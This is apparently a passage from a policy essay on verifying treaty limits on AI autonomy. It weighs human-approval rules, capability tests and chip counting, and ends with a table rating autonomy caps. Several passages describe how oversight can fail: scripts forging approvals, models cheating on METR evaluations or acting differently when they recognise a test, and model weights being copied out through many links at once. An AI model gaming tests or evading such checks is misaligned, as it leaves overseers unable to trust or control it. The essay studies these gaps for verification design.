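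Inspectors who repeat a model's computation can establish exactly what input it received, but not whether a person or a script sent it. The model receives an approval as text, so the word "approved" produces the same input and the same result whichever of them sent it. Power meters and bandwidth monitors reveal even less because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, they cannot be used to verify the content of a computation.

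Engineers could narrow the gap by attesting the surrounding program too. Inspectors might require it to run on monitored machines and to accept only approvals signed with a physical key that an employee holds. This would be closer to the sealed records proposed for drones than to counting chips, and it would have a similar weakness. An employee could leave the key plugged in and let a script sign the approvals.

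Developers could also build the rule into the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. If developers trained a model to wait for approval before certain actions, inspectors could check compliance partly by confirming that the chips ran only that model. Scher and Thiergart think such training is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Even a model trained this way might act on a false approval message.

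### Testing what a model can do

Negotiators could instead limit how much a model can do alone. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A treaty might ban models with a time horizon above 24 hours.

METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The lower figure would put the model well within a 24-hour limit, while the higher one would be more than 11 times the limit. These estimates differ by a factor of about 24, whereas the measurements in the American dispute over Soviet nuclear tests were accurate to within a factor of two. A treaty could specify how to score cheating, which would settle whether a model complied but not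 how much it could do.

Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the model the company actually used. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, could let them run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. A dishonest company that recognized a test from the wording of the questions might still answer with a weaker model, though Baker and colleagues think tests may be difficult to recognize. The model itself may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which is also a problem for audits of approval rules.

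Even a perfect test would enforce a different rule from a limit on autonomy. A company would break the 24-hour limit just by owning a capable model, even if its staff carefully approved every action, while a company that let a weaker model act alone would comply.

### The case for counting chips anyway

Chips are still much easier to monitor than approvals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that advanced AI requires huge amounts of computing power, which had doubled about every six months for a decade. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, although clusters of under 100 may be very hard to find. If an autonomy cap is meant to prevent more capable agents from appearing, limiting large training runs addresses that danger before anyone has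 to monitor an approval.

Chip counting has already begun for export controls. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system can verify the identity and location of more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. But *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as fast as H100s and were gathered in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

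A training limit also weakens as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train now would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in just over two years at the lower rate, or about seven months at the higher one. The draft treaty provides for lowering its thresholds and restricting research in response, but Scher is himself uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

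The limit is even less effective against models that already exist. Barnett writes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train an advanced model but only a few to run it. Running a model for longer can make it more capable, and a model that could automate AI research might drive rapid progress through inference alone. A government also could not easily prove that it had deleted such a model, since anyone with access can copy the files.

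The ban would also cover some harmless work. A hospital network training a large diagnostic model, with doctors approving every result, would face the same limit as a company building agents that act without asking permission. The draft treaty allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses that officials consider safe. But officials would then have to judge what a model is for, and counting chips and computation was supposed to avoid that kind of judgment.

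### Which autonomy caps convert

| Autonomy cap | Countable substitute | How well it converts |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs no more than 10,000 agents at once | Limit on computing power for inference | Well, as a ceiling on working agents, if negotiators keep revising it |
| No AI copies itself out of its data center | Limit on the data that can leave | Well for declared data centers, but not for copies already elsewhere |
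| No new AI can work alone for longer than today's models | Training ceiling and approved models | Partly, until training methods improve or existing models gain from running longer |
| AI leads no more than 25 percent of a company's research | Limit on computing power for research | Poorly, because it limits the amount of AI research but not the share |
| No agent works for more than eight hours without human input | None | Not at all |
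| A person approves certain actions | None | Not at all, unless inspectors also monitor the approval software |

A ban on copying a model converts well into a limit on how fast data can leave a building, because a large model takes time to send. The biggest openly available models are about one terabyte, which would take nearly 12 days to send at one megabyte a second. The limit would have to cover the whole building's combined traffic, because someone with 100 links of that speed could send a different part of the model through each and finish in under three hours.

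Limiting computation could still reduce the harm when a company breaks an approval rule, much as Germany's shortage of submarines did in 1939. A company with 500 chips could switch off human approval in a moment, but on the earlier figures it could run only 10,000 agents without supervision.
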